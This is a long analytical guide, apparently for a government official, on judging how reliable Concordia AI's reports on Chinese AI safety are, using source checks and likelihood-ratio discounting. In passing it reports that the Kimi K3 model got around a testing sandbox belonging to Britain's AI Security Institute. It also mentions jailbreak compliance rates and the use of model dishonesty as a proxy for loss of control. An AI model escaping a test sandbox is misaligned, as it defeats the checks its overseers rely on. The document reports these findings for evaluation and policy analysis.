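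Concordia AI's research is more careful on this question. Four months after the Time article, Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that experts, and not yet the top political leadership, were still driving the discussion of frontier risks at the World Internet Conference, a major official event. The two statements are compatible because Tse was writing about AI safety in general, while the newsletter covered the discussion of severe risks at one conference. The newsletter is the better source for a minister who wants to know what China's leaders think about losing control of AI.

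Under the coding scheme, Tse's article praises the Chinese leadership and criticises Washington. Authors at state universities sometimes write the same way. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's article on the website of a Tsinghua University centre, credits China with a "distinctive contribution" to the debate on AI governance and describes the American company Anthropic's cautious release of its Mythos model as partly a claim to the moral high ground. Such writing carries little risk in Beijing, so it is weak evidence of an author's independence. It is not evidence of insincerity either, because a sincere author would write the same article.

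You can't always tell research from advocacy by a publication's label. The 2024 report includes a slide with four proposals for working with China, which Concordia AI clearly marks as its own. They include joint steps to reduce frontier risks and more international funding for safety research. The official can cite the report's findings as research, and the slide and the Time article as evidence of what Concordia AI wants governments to do.

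### Other reasons for a mild tone

Policy writers are often polite wherever they live. In a paper on CnAISDA that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published in Washington, Singer and colleagues observe that China has "begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks" from frontier AI. That sentence would fit the tone of Concordia AI's newsletter.

Early in 2026, Concordia AI also helped host a workshop on AI crises on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference, with partners including Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes. An organization that wants Chinese and Western experts to attend its meetings has reason to be tactful about Chinese and Western governments. Concordia AI's commercial and official ties in China give it further reason to be tactful about the Chinese government.

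The wish to correct a mistake can also shape a report's tone. An author who thinks, as Tse does, that Americans underrate China's concern about AI safety will tend to pick out evidence of that concern. People can reach this view without any pressure from Beijing. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China also argues that China takes AI risk seriously. Yet her podcast suggests, based on China's handling of Covid-19, that after a major AI incident the government would close itself off rather than share what had happened. The coded passages from Concordia AI contain nothing as blunt about how the state might behave.

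Colville, who writes from an Australian think tank, differs from Concordia AI in a similar way. He says Chinese laboratories have "an opacity problem", which is no harsher than Concordia AI's remark in 2024 that company ethics practices were largely a black box. But he adds that even laboratories that want to disclose their findings are "at the mercy of the government". Concordia AI usually doesn't mention the government's role when it faults the companies.

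These explanations predict different patterns. An author who is polite by habit should be polite about everyone, and one who wants cooperation should be mild about both governments. An author who fears officials should be most careful about Chinese leaders and ministries, and more willing to criticise companies and foreigners. Concordia AI's research is also mild about the US government. When the United States called a new UN panel on AI an overreach, Concordia AI quoted the objection without criticising it. This fits habit or a wish for cooperation better than fear. The coded sample contains no criticism of ministries, which is consistent with all three explanations.

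Ten sentences about ministries are too few to tell these explanations apart. A better test would be to code the criticism in a year of Concordia AI's newsletters and a year of a Western newsletter on Chinese AI policy. If the Western authors criticised companies about as often as Concordia AI did, but ministries much more often, fear of officials or dependence on them would become a more likely explanation for Concordia AI's mildness.

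## How to check a report's claims against other evidence

A 107-slide report contains hundreds of claims, and the foreign ministry official may have only an afternoon to check them. She should start with the claims that would change her advice to the minister if they were wrong. How she checks each claim depends on its type.

| Kind of claim | Example from Concordia AI | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a public document | The science minister called for equal emphasis on development and governance | Find the Chinese original, read all of it, compare the summary's wording and emphasis |
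| Count | Nearly 15 safety papers a month | Open the data, read the inclusion rules, recount a sample, look for a total to compare it with |
| Model test | Safety against loss of control has not improved | Find out who ran the test, on which models and with which questions, then look for another tester |
| Expert opinion | Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks | Find the full quotation, find out whom the speaker works for, look for experts who disagree |
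| Private information | Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private | Ask how the author knows, look for another participant's account, otherwise attribute the claim to the author |

Expert opinions are quick to check, and other writers often quote only part of them. When Tse told CNA that experts in the two countries largely agree, he added that they differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". For a minister preparing for talks, that difference may matter more than the agreement. Other prominent people in Chinese AI also sound less worried than Tse's remark suggests. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American developers were debating. Xu runs a technology company and Tse works with safety specialists,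 so each may be accurately describing the people he knows. The official can quote either man, but she would need a survey to support a claim about what Chinese experts in general think.

### Finding the original and keeping a copy

Concordia AI often prints Chinese names and titles beside the English ones, which makes its sources easier to trace. A reader who knows no Chinese can take these steps:

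1. Paste the Chinese title, or the author's Chinese name and a distinctive phrase, into a search engine in quotation marks.
2. Choose the copy on the issuing body's own website, and note its date and whether it is a draft or the final version.
3. Put the passage through two translation tools. If they disagree on a word that matters, ask someone who reads Chinese.
4. Save the page as a PDF, store another copy in a public web archive, and write down the date.

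An official English version can't replace the Chinese one, because the two sometimes differ in substance.

A page that won't load may still be online. The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution report that the CAC's filing system for generative AI services would not open, apparently because it blocks automated or foreign visitors. They also report that the CAC posts more accessible lists of approved services on its main website.

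A document can also have more than one version. ChinAI dates CAICT's research report on AI safety to November 2025. A PDF on CAICT's website seems to be the same report, but it has January 2026 on the cover and a second title with the term "blue book", so it may be a reissue. Anyone checking a translated quotation against the PDF should first check that the translator used that version.

### Telling confirmation from repetition

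A second source confirms a claim only if it could have avoided the first source's mistakes. Readers can judge this by finding out where each source got its information and whether the two share data or authors.

News stories are often not independent of each other. The CNA article that quotes Tse and NDTV's *Explained* begin with the same sentence, and NDTV's version mentions requests for comment from the news agency Reuters, so a reader who counted them as two sources would probably be counting one agency's reporting twice. AI Frontiers also states that its article on Chinese AI safety draws largely on a paper by the same writers, Singer and colleagues' study of CnAISDA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more independent of Concordia AI, but not entirely, since Ng contributed to it.

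Sometimes it is unclear whether two sources describe the same event. NDTV reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, and credits the finding to the American firm Frontier Security. These could be two incidents, or one in which the American firm used British testing software. The official should find the tester's own report before she tells anyone who discovered the problem or how often it has happened.

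### The science minister's essay

Yin Hejun's essay appeared in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine that the CAC oversees. Concordia AI summarised it at length in its newsletter and then in three points on a slide of the 2024 report. A reader on an online forum saw the summaries and skimmed a Google translation of the Chinese text.

The forum reader didn't report any errors in the summaries. The reader thought the essay came from a government that wants to speed up AI as it would any useful technology, and that has little interest in the idea of human-level general AI. Concordia AI had drawn a similar conclusion in its newsletter, noting that the essay contained little discussion of frontier safety. The forum reader had already seen Concordia AI's summary, so the two conclusions are only partly independent.

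A summary can be accurate and still change the emphasis. One of the slide's three points gives Yin's view that AI is the "largest variable" in competition between countries, and the other two cover governance, ethics and international cooperation. According to the newsletter, Yin's essay had one paragraph on ethics policy and one on international cooperation, and it also described China's past AI development, its achievements and its plans. Governance therefore seems to get a larger share of the slide than of the essay. A reader can check this by counting the paragraphs on each subject in the original.

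It also helps to read the text around a quotation. On the slide, Concordia AI quotes Yin's call for "equal emphasis on development and governance". In the newsletter, it also quotes his advice to "avoid suppressing innovation due to improper governance". The second quotation shows that Yin is warning regulators as well as supporting them. Concordia AI didn't hide this side of his argument, since it calls official views ambivalent on the slide. But a minister who saw only the words "equal emphasis" would misunderstand the essay.

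Machine translation can make word counts misleading. The forum reader's Google Translate version used "universal AI" twice and "general AI" once. Both phrases can be translations of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, so searching the original for the Chinese term is safer. Another forum user doubted that machine translation could convey what officials signal when they echo earlier party guidance.

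Specialists have often already done this work for important speeches. After Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Sheehan published a full translation with 29 footnotes, and DigiChina's *Forum* collected several specialists' views. The official can compare their readings with Concordia AI's. Even if they all agree on what Xi meant, she needs other evidence to find out what his government has done.

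### The count of papers

Concordia AI reported in 2024 that output had risen from 6 to nearly 15 papers a month. This finding is based on about 130 papers in all, few enough for a reader to check a sample in an afternoon.

The inclusion rules affect the result. Concordia AI counted papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", a different category from papers from Chinese institutions. Its key research groups included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers were in the United States. It also counted work on watermarks and deepfake detection. That is reasonable, but a government mainly worried about loss of control might want to exclude such papers. A reader could pick 20 papers at random from the database and check how many fit her own definition.

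Excluding papers on smaller models may have made the increase look bigger than it was. Researchers everywhere were moving from smaller models to large ones in 2023 and 2024. A laboratory that had studied attacks on small models for years would have entered the count when it switched, even if it did no more safety research than before.

The total number of AI papers was also growing. Concordia AI's count of safety papers rose by a factor of about two and a half. If all Chinese papers on large models rose by the same factor, safety's share of the research did not change. The 2024 report does not give that total, so to calculate the share, a reader would have to count all papers on large models over the same months, using the same rule about authors.

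According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's database showed 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, up from "a couple" a month in 2023. The show notes call this a more than tenfold rise. But Concordia AI's own figure for 2023 was 6 a month, which makes the rise eight- to tenfold. Since early 2024, the number has at most roughly quadrupled. The host may have been speaking loosely, or Concordia AI may have reclassified older papers. A reader can find out by counting the 2023 papers in the current database. The 60 per cent rise reported in Jewish World Review comes from Concordia AI's 2026 report, so it is not separate confirmation.

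The host also estimated that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. China has caught up if the true number is near 50, but it is far behind if the number is in the hundreds.

None of these figures measures quality. In 2024, Concordia AI tried to estimate it from the honours of each group's senior researchers. In 8 of the 11 key groups, at least one senior researcher had received or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or was on a Stanford list of the most-cited scientists. Researchers could have earned either honour for work unrelated to safety. Concordia AI called these measures "incomplete and lagging" and encouraged readers to judge the papers for themselves. Replication by other laboratories, or a developer changing a model because of a result, would be more direct evidence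 of quality.

A count of papers is also weak evidence of influence. The number of papers more than doubled in six months, and China issued no binding rules on frontier AI in that time. The official can tell her minister that Chinese authors publish several times as many papers on the safety of large models as they did in 2023, but the numbers don't show that Chinese models have become safer or that officials have read the papers.

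### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI's monitor rates models with two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model could do or help someone do. For example, a model may have to break into practice computer systems or find mistakes in biology lab procedures. Safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and a Risk Index combines the two, so a powerful model with weak safeguards gets the worst rating.

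The Risk Index can therefore rise even when safeguards have not got worse. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded so far had risen over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, models that reason step by step before answering were much more capable than others but about equally safe. The official can't tell from a rise in the index alone whether safeguards got worse.

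The finding from early 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated, needs careful interpretation. Nobody can directly measure whether people would lose control of a model, so testers use substitutes. In its first report, Concordia AI used honesty as one substitute, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. At that time, 30 per cent of models scored below 50 out of 100 on the honesty test. A lack of progress on such tests is worrying, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to escape human control.

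In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the monitor less than a month earlier. By then the website also covered manipulation, which the first report had not. If Concordia AI also changed the tests or the formula, part of the rise may come from the new method. The simplest check is to find a model rated under both versions. If the model had not changed but its index rose, the method explains at least some of the increase.

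Many of the tests are public and many Chinese models are free to download, so a government with technical staff could run the same test on the same model and compare scores. The staff should also try new jailbreaks, because developers can train a model to do well on a public test. Concordia AI may have legal reasons not to publish every working attack, but the staff can write their own.

FAR.AI's work is the best-known outside comparison. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave's jailbreak tests and Concordia AI's monitor rank developers in the same order, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top and Chinese developers at the bottom. Because the two organizations work in different countries and have no obvious reason to make the same mistake, the match supports Concordia AI's ranking of safeguards. It isn't evidence for the Risk Index, which also depends on capability, or for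 claims about loss of control, because resisting a jailbreak is different from behaving honestly. Anthropic also sponsors the podcast and does well in both rankings, so a careful reader would take the order from Gleave's published results instead.

A ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps. The host argues that most of the reported difference between American and Chinese models would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. The choice of models matters in government testing too. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American models complied with 8 per cent, but they all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, while Concordia AI works with Chinese companies, so their agreement that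 DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's is fairly strong evidence.

Chinese government-linked tests are less useful for checking Concordia AI's results. CAICT withheld most of the model names in its 2025 results, so readers can't compare its ranking with Concordia AI's. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests name models, but they follow a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates a report to which Concordia AI staff contributed. If its results match those of Concordia AI's monitor, they are weaker confirmation than matching results from FAR.AI or CAISI would be.

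### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) notes that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Others joined later.

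These promises are separate from the ones that 17 Chinese companies made through the AI Industry Alliance in December 2024, and a company can keep one set while breaking the other. The two are easy to confuse because their wording is similar and both cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), openness about what models can do, and staff structures for safety.

A promise to publish something is easier to check than most promises, because anyone can look for the document. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American research group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks. They include companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates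 but none from China.

Concordia AI's 2024 report came out too early to cover the Seoul commitments, and Concordia's later criticism of companies' disclosures was about the domestic commitments. The Concordia and AI Frontiers accounts are compatible and both unflattering, but neither confirms the other, because they concern different promises. Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 framework doesn't change the finding either, since the laboratory had not signed the Seoul commitments.

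The finding needs an update. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai released a joint framework for models that anyone can download, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Five of the named contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai. This is the first sign in the evidence here that a Chinese signatory has moved towards keeping the Seoul promise, 21 months after the deadline. To decide whether Z.ai has kept it, a reader would have to find out whether:

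- Z.ai has adopted the framework as company policy, or has only helped to write a proposal for the industry
- the framework defines intolerable risks clearly enough for an outsider to tell when a model has reached one
- Z.ai has committed itself to specific action if that happens

Concordia AI can explain what the framework means, but it can't judge it independently because it helped write the document. A group that grades such frameworks would be a better judge, though even a fairly good framework might get a low mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found many of the commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. A developer that copied the best practice of every other company would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

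The host of The Cognitive Revolution suspects that Chinese companies did not publish frameworks because both they and the government consider standard-setting the government's job. This explanation is a plausible guess, based partly on anonymous conversations. If Z.ai adopts the new framework without trouble from officials, the explanation will look weaker, at least for that company.

Western companies have also been inconsistent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how companies across the industry weakened earlier promises, and Anthropic has dropped firm commitments from its policy. The official can report that Chinese signatories missed the Seoul deadline, but she should add that some Western companies published frameworks and later weakened them.

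### What nobody can check from abroad

Some claims cannot be checked against public evidence. Hinton could confirm that his private meetings with Chinese officials took place and describe what he said, but a foreign reader has no way to learn what the officials told each other afterwards. Readers can, however, compare Concordia AI's account of the opening ceremony at the same conference, which it says its staff attended, with the official summary of the premier's speech.

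A government may publicly back an organization without disclosing the details of their relationship. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has publicly confirmed that the government supports CnAISDA. But according to AI Frontiers, the association had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website in 2025. A foreign reader can't tell who approves its statements or whether ministers act on its advice.

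Companies' internal practice is just as hard to see. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, tries to grade it from outside in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to Axios, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public material and a survey. The survey relies on companies' descriptions of themselves, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer it. Readers can therefore know less about all four, but their silence isn't evidence of a specifically Chinese rule or fear.

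Claims about regulators are also hard to check. The Cognitive Revolution's host heard that Chinese AI companies deal with the CAC every week and sometimes every day. If that is right, officials know far more about the models than any published document shows. They may be correcting problems that outsiders never hear about, or they may spend most of their time with the companies talking about political content. No published document records what the two sides discuss.

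An official briefing a minister can check a private claim by looking for later public effects. If a source says that officials privately agreed to take loss of control more seriously, she can look for a new standard, budget or rule that reflects it. If a company says that its safety team can stop a release, she can look for a case where the company delayed a release and explained why. Such a result makes the private claim more believable, though it could have had another cause. Without one, she should write "Concordia AI reports that" before the claim and tell the minister that no independent source has confirmed it.

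## How far to discount what a report says

After an afternoon of checking, the foreign ministry official still has statements that nobody outside China can confirm. She has to decide how much to discount them, which means giving them less weight because of the conditions under which they were written. AI developers have the same problem. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico story that a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. The researchers couldn't look up the answer, so they had to decide how far to trust the people briefing them.

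Readers tend to discount a report according to where it comes from, accept its sourced claims until somebody contradicts them, or discount each claim according to its subject and type.

### Discounting by origin

Some readers discount everything from a body that the party-state controls. The best reason is that officials can change a text before publication without leaving a trace. A foreigner who reads no Chinese is unlikely to be able to tell which sentences they changed. If a minister would lose more by trusting a false reassurance than by missing a true one, ignoring all such reassurances may be safer.

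Rosen (2026) comes close to this position in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he attacks Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a discussion with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Rosen objects to taking lessons on AI ethics from a country that abuses human rights, but doesn't discuss what either man said. He links the event to an OpenAI report on apparent covert operations, in which users in China generated social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. But a professor who speaks under his own name is a different kind of source from an anonymous account, because anyone can look up his employer and dispute his argument.

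This rule is also hard to apply consistently. A reader who discounts official reassurances because the state controls them must also discount official scorn. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on American laboratories to pace their development of AI, the state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China. ChinaTalk lists such dismissive responses among the evidence people cite to argue that China cares less about AI risk. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks the scorn is misleading, because Beijing is already planning a good deal of AI regulation.

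A claim isn't false just because a state newspaper made it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe made a milder version of China Daily's point in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware). He believes many people in the industry are sincere in their views on safety, but he also sees a commercial conflict of interest. His view gives the official some evidence, while China Daily's gives her almost none, because the newspaper would probably have attacked Amodei whether or not he was sincere.

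### Accepting what is sourced

Other readers accept a sourced statement until somebody contradicts it. If an author in Beijing cites a public document and describes it correctly, her location doesn't make the document any less real. A reader who only distrusts China hasn't found an error, and could raise the same general suspicion about every publisher that has funders or a government to please.

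Much Western analysis of China relies on documents in this way. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment cited research papers, public statements and government texts as "mounting evidence" that China shared other countries' concerns about extreme risks. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, accepts Concordia AI's data but also compares its ranking with FAR.AI's. He concluded that the cynical view, that Xi's phrase "loss of control" really just refers to social control, was incomplete but not wrong.

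Trusting a report until somebody contradicts it works only where people are free to contradict it. Wang argues that the Chinese government has crushed the groups that might do so, leaving no independent network of digital rights organizations, unions, investigative journalists and public-interest lawyers to challenge the state and the big technology companies. If Concordia AI overrated a Chinese model, a foreign tester could show the error within weeks. But an overly favorable account of how a ministry enforces the rules might stand for years, because the people who knew better would have nowhere safe to publish.

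Readers can also misunderstand a genuine document. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers in the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments. In reply, Alex Colville of China Media Project pointed to the CAC's politically focused standards, which most of the signatories had contributed to. He thinks these standards are probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by "AI safety and security".

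Neither man disputes the text of the commitments. Colville shows that the companies work under a political definition of safety, but this doesn't make their promises on severe risks empty. A company can censor its chatbot and also test whether it helps people build weapons.

### Discounting by subject

A reader can discount claims by different amounts depending on their subject and type, because some are riskier to make than others. An author in Beijing risks almost nothing by describing a published standard. She takes a greater risk by criticising a ministry, and she could lose her freedom for describing the army's drones.

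Wang says that surveillance is dangerous to criticise but that people can discuss job losses publicly, which supports this approach. Colville advises caution about Chinese ideas of safety but thinks scientists and officials on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. ChinaTalk cites some evidence that China is less concerned about AI risk and some that it is now "safety-pilled", but argues that the reality is messier than either claim. None of them offers a rule for reading Concordia AI, but their arguments fit this approach better than the other two.

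The main objection to discounting by subject is that it leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. Someone who dislikes a finding can decide that its subject must be sensitive and discount it heavily. A single rule for every subject is cruder but harder to abuse. The official can reduce this risk by writing down how sensitive each subject is before she reads the findings. With that precaution, discounting by subject is the best of the three rules, because the pressure on authors differs by subject.

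### Criticism of Concordia AI

Published criticism of Concordia AI by name is hard to find. Rosen, Wang and Colville don't mention it in these articles, and Maxwell quotes no critics of its American visit. One commenter on the American blog Astral Codex Ten came closest, writing that Concordia AI tries to play a bridging role and that its people are "very careful about their positioning". That could be a compliment or a warning.

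No one has publicly made a detailed accusation against Concordia AI, although its 2024 conflict-of-interest statement addresses an obvious possible one. The lack of critics is only weak evidence that its work is accurate, because many of the people best placed to find a mistake also attend its events or hope to work with it, and many others can't read its Chinese sources.

Ng explained the argument behind the work on a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, which introduced Concordia AI as "independent". She said some influential people had claimed that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. This raised the question of how much China did care, and an author who starts from that question may look harder for signs of concern than for signs of indifference.

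### The likelihood ratio

The three rules differ in what they assume about one number, the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable a statement, or a silence, is if a claim is true than if it is false. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start with the prior, which is how likely the claim seemed before reading the report, and turn it into odds by dividing the chance that it is true by the chance that it is false. A prior of 50 per cent gives odds of 1.
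2. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio.
3. Turn the result back into a probability by dividing the new odds by the new odds plus one.

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for authors in Beijing. Each example starts from a prior of 50 per cent.

**Praise.** Suppose Concordia AI praised a ministry for enforcing its testing rules well. The official thinks such praise would be 90 per cent likely if enforcement was good, and still 60 per cent likely if it was bad, because Concordia AI loses nothing by being polite. The ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so her odds that enforcement is good rise from 1 to 1.5. She should therefore become a little more confident that it is good, moving from 50 per cent to 60 per cent (1.5 divided by 2.5).

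Criticism from an author who depends on official goodwill is rare, but it is strong evidence when it appears. Suppose Concordia AI wrote that enforcement was bad. Such an author might publish that only 30 per cent of the time when it was true, and 3 per cent of the time when it was false. The criticism would then be ten times as likely to appear if enforcement was bad, and a reader who had put the chance of bad enforcement at 50 per cent would raise it to 91 per cent.

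Silence about a forbidden subject is weak evidence that nothing happened. Suppose the official wonders whether the army has had a serious accident with an AI drone. The subject is effectively forbidden, so silence is 95 per cent likely if there was an accident and certain if there wasn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95, so silence lowers her belief only from 50 to 49 per cent. Now suppose she wonders whether a private company released a chatbot without testing it. An author who is free to discuss this would stay silent only 40 per cent of the time if it had happened, and always if it hadn't. The ratio is 0.4, so silence lowers her belief from 50 to 29 per cent.

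A reader who dismisses everything from Beijing assumes that a statement is as likely to be published if it is false as if it is true. That is a likelihood ratio of 1, so no statement can change her mind. A reader who accepts every sourced statement assumes that authors seldom publish false ones, which makes the ratios high. Discounting by subject means estimating a separate ratio for each kind of statement.

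Several reports can also be worth no more than one if they share a source. Suppose a newspaper and a foreign think tank repeat Concordia AI's praise of the ministry, and all three rely on the same ministry document. The newspaper and the think tank would have repeated the praise whether or not the document was accurate, so they add no evidence, and belief should stay at 60 per cent. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of the three reports would give odds of about 3.4 and wrongly raise belief to 77 per cent. If the think tank had also interviewed some of the companies, its report might justify multiplying the odds by a further 1.2, which would raise belief from 60 to 64 per cent.

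### How much the assumptions matter

A reader's prior can matter more than the report. The two rival claims in ChinaTalk show how widely priors may differ. Someone who thinks China is unconcerned about AI risk might put the chance of good enforcement at 20 per cent, while someone who thinks it is "safety-pilled" might put it at 80. The table shows how each kind of statement or silence changes these priors.

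| Evidence | Likely if the claim is true | Likely if it is false | Ratio | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of a ministry | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| Criticism of a ministry | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| Criticism of a private firm | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Silence on a forbidden subject | 95% | 100% | 0.95 | 19% | 49% | 79% |
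| Silence on a free subject | 40% | 100% | 0.4 | 9% | 29% | 62% |

The claim in each row is the statement made in the praise or criticism. For silence, the claim is that a problem exists. After reading the same praise, the sceptic thinks the claim is 27 per cent likely to be true and the optimist 86 per cent, so praise from Beijing can't settle their disagreement. Criticism of a ministry has a much larger effect, moving even a reader who began at 20 per cent to 71 per cent.

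The ratios are just as open to dispute. If undeserved criticism of a ministry is 10 per cent likely rather than 3, the ratio drops from 10 to 3, and belief rises only to 75 per cent. If an author would praise a ministry 85 per cent of the time when it was doing badly, her praise raises belief only from 50 to 51 per cent. A subject that people seem free to discuss may also be restricted, or nobody may have had the money to study it. If, for either reason, silence is 80 per cent likely even when the problem exists, belief falls only to 44 per cent, not 29.

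Criticism of a private firm should raise a reader's belief less than criticism of a ministry, because publishing it is less risky for the author. She may publish it on weaker evidence, and she has reasons to publish it besides its truth. It makes her look independent to foreign readers, and it can direct blame away from the ministry that approved the firm's product. The table therefore gives undeserved criticism of a firm a 15 per cent chance, five times the figure for a ministry. Criticism of Washington is safer still. If it is 80 per cent likely when deserved and 50 per cent likely when not, it raises a reader's belief that the criticism is deserved only from 50 to 62 per cent.

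Criticism of a firm deserves more weight if the firm pays the author or has powerful friends, because the author then risks more by publishing it. Concordia AI doesn't name its clients, so a reader can't tell which of its criticisms carried that risk.

If the official expects an author to criticise firms freely, she should also learn more from a report that doesn't criticise them. On the table's figures, a report that covers a firm's safety record without criticising it lowers her estimate of the chance of a failing from 50 to 32 per cent. A similar report on a ministry lowers it only to 42 per cent.

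The official could replace some of her guesses with a track record. In 2025, for instance, *AI Safety in China #20* suggested that new language from the leadership might mean faster work on AI safety standards. She could collect 30 such forecasts from old issues and count how many came true. Praise is harder to check, because she would need cases where later evidence showed whether the ministry had deserved it.

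### What to write in a briefing note

Discounting each claim separately works better than discounting a whole report, because a single paragraph can contain several types of claim. In one passage of *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI quoted the official phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", said the government had never used those words about AI before, took them as a sign of "heightened concern", and made its forecast about standards. The quotation takes minutes to check, but confirming that the phrase was new means searching years of documents. The claim about concern is an inference about what officials think, and they could have chosen the same words for another reason.

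Reports also often attach an inference to a count. In the summary reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Concordia AI wrote that research by at least 13 notable laboratories showed growing interest among Chinese scientists. That may be true, but scientists also choose topics because they are funded or fashionable, so the official should report the number separately from the explanation.

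The table suggests how to treat each type of claim. The examples about ministries, companies and private meetings are invented.

| Type of claim | Treatment | Wording for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a published text | No discount after checking the original | "Chinese leaders described the risks of AI as 'unprecedented' in April 2025." |
| Claim that something is new | Small discount, since the author may have missed an earlier case | "Concordia AI believes officials had not used this phrase about AI before." |
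| Count | Small discount; give the date and what the author counted | "In 2023 Concordia AI counted at least 13 notable Chinese laboratories with preprints on AI safety." |
| Model test | Small discount if an independent tester agrees | "Concordia AI and an American group both found Chinese models' safeguards weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's." |
| Inference about officials' thinking | Large discount; offer another explanation | "Concordia AI sees the phrase as a sign of greater concern. It may also be aimed at foreign governments." |
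| Forecast | Judge by the author's past forecasts | "Concordia AI thought in 2025 that work on standards might speed up." |
| Praise of leaders or a ministry | Large discount | "Concordia AI praises the ministry's enforcement. We have found no independent evidence." |
| Criticism of leaders or a ministry | Large bonus | "Concordia AI, which depends on official contacts, found the ministry's enforcement weak." |
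| Criticism of a private firm | Small bonus; look at the evidence | "Concordia AI found no published safety tests for the company's model." |
| Criticism of a foreign government | Little or no bonus | "Concordia AI argues that Washington should do more." |
| Private conversation | Large discount unless another participant confirms it | "Concordia AI reports that officials raised the subject privately. Nobody else has confirmed this." |
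| Silence on a forbidden or excluded subject | No conclusion | "The report does not cover military AI. We need another source." |
| Silence on a safe subject that the author studied | Modest evidence against a problem | "Concordia AI reviewed the companies' practices and reported no such case." |

The official should show the minister, in her wording, how far she discounts a weak source. If she leaves out a doubtful claim, the minister can't tell whether she rejected it or never saw it. She should also keep her estimates of the ratios out of the note, because a figure such as 60 per cent would look like a measurement when it only reflects her assumptions.

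### Common errors

Discounting every statement equally gives too little weight to criticism. Suppose the official treats every statement from Beijing as if it had the 1.5 ratio of polite praise. Criticism of a ministry would then raise her belief to only 60 per cent, when it should have reached 91 per cent. A reader who applies a flat discount out of suspicion of China can therefore end up thinking better of Chinese regulators than the evidence allows. She would also give too little weight to Concordia AI's poor scores for Chinese models.

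**Double counting.** Politico and Maxwell together provide only one account of Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI. Readers can also discount a report twice for the same reason. The 60 per cent chance of undeserved praise already allows for politeness, client fees and fear of officials, so the official would be doing this if she lowered her belief again because Concordia AI works with the ministry.

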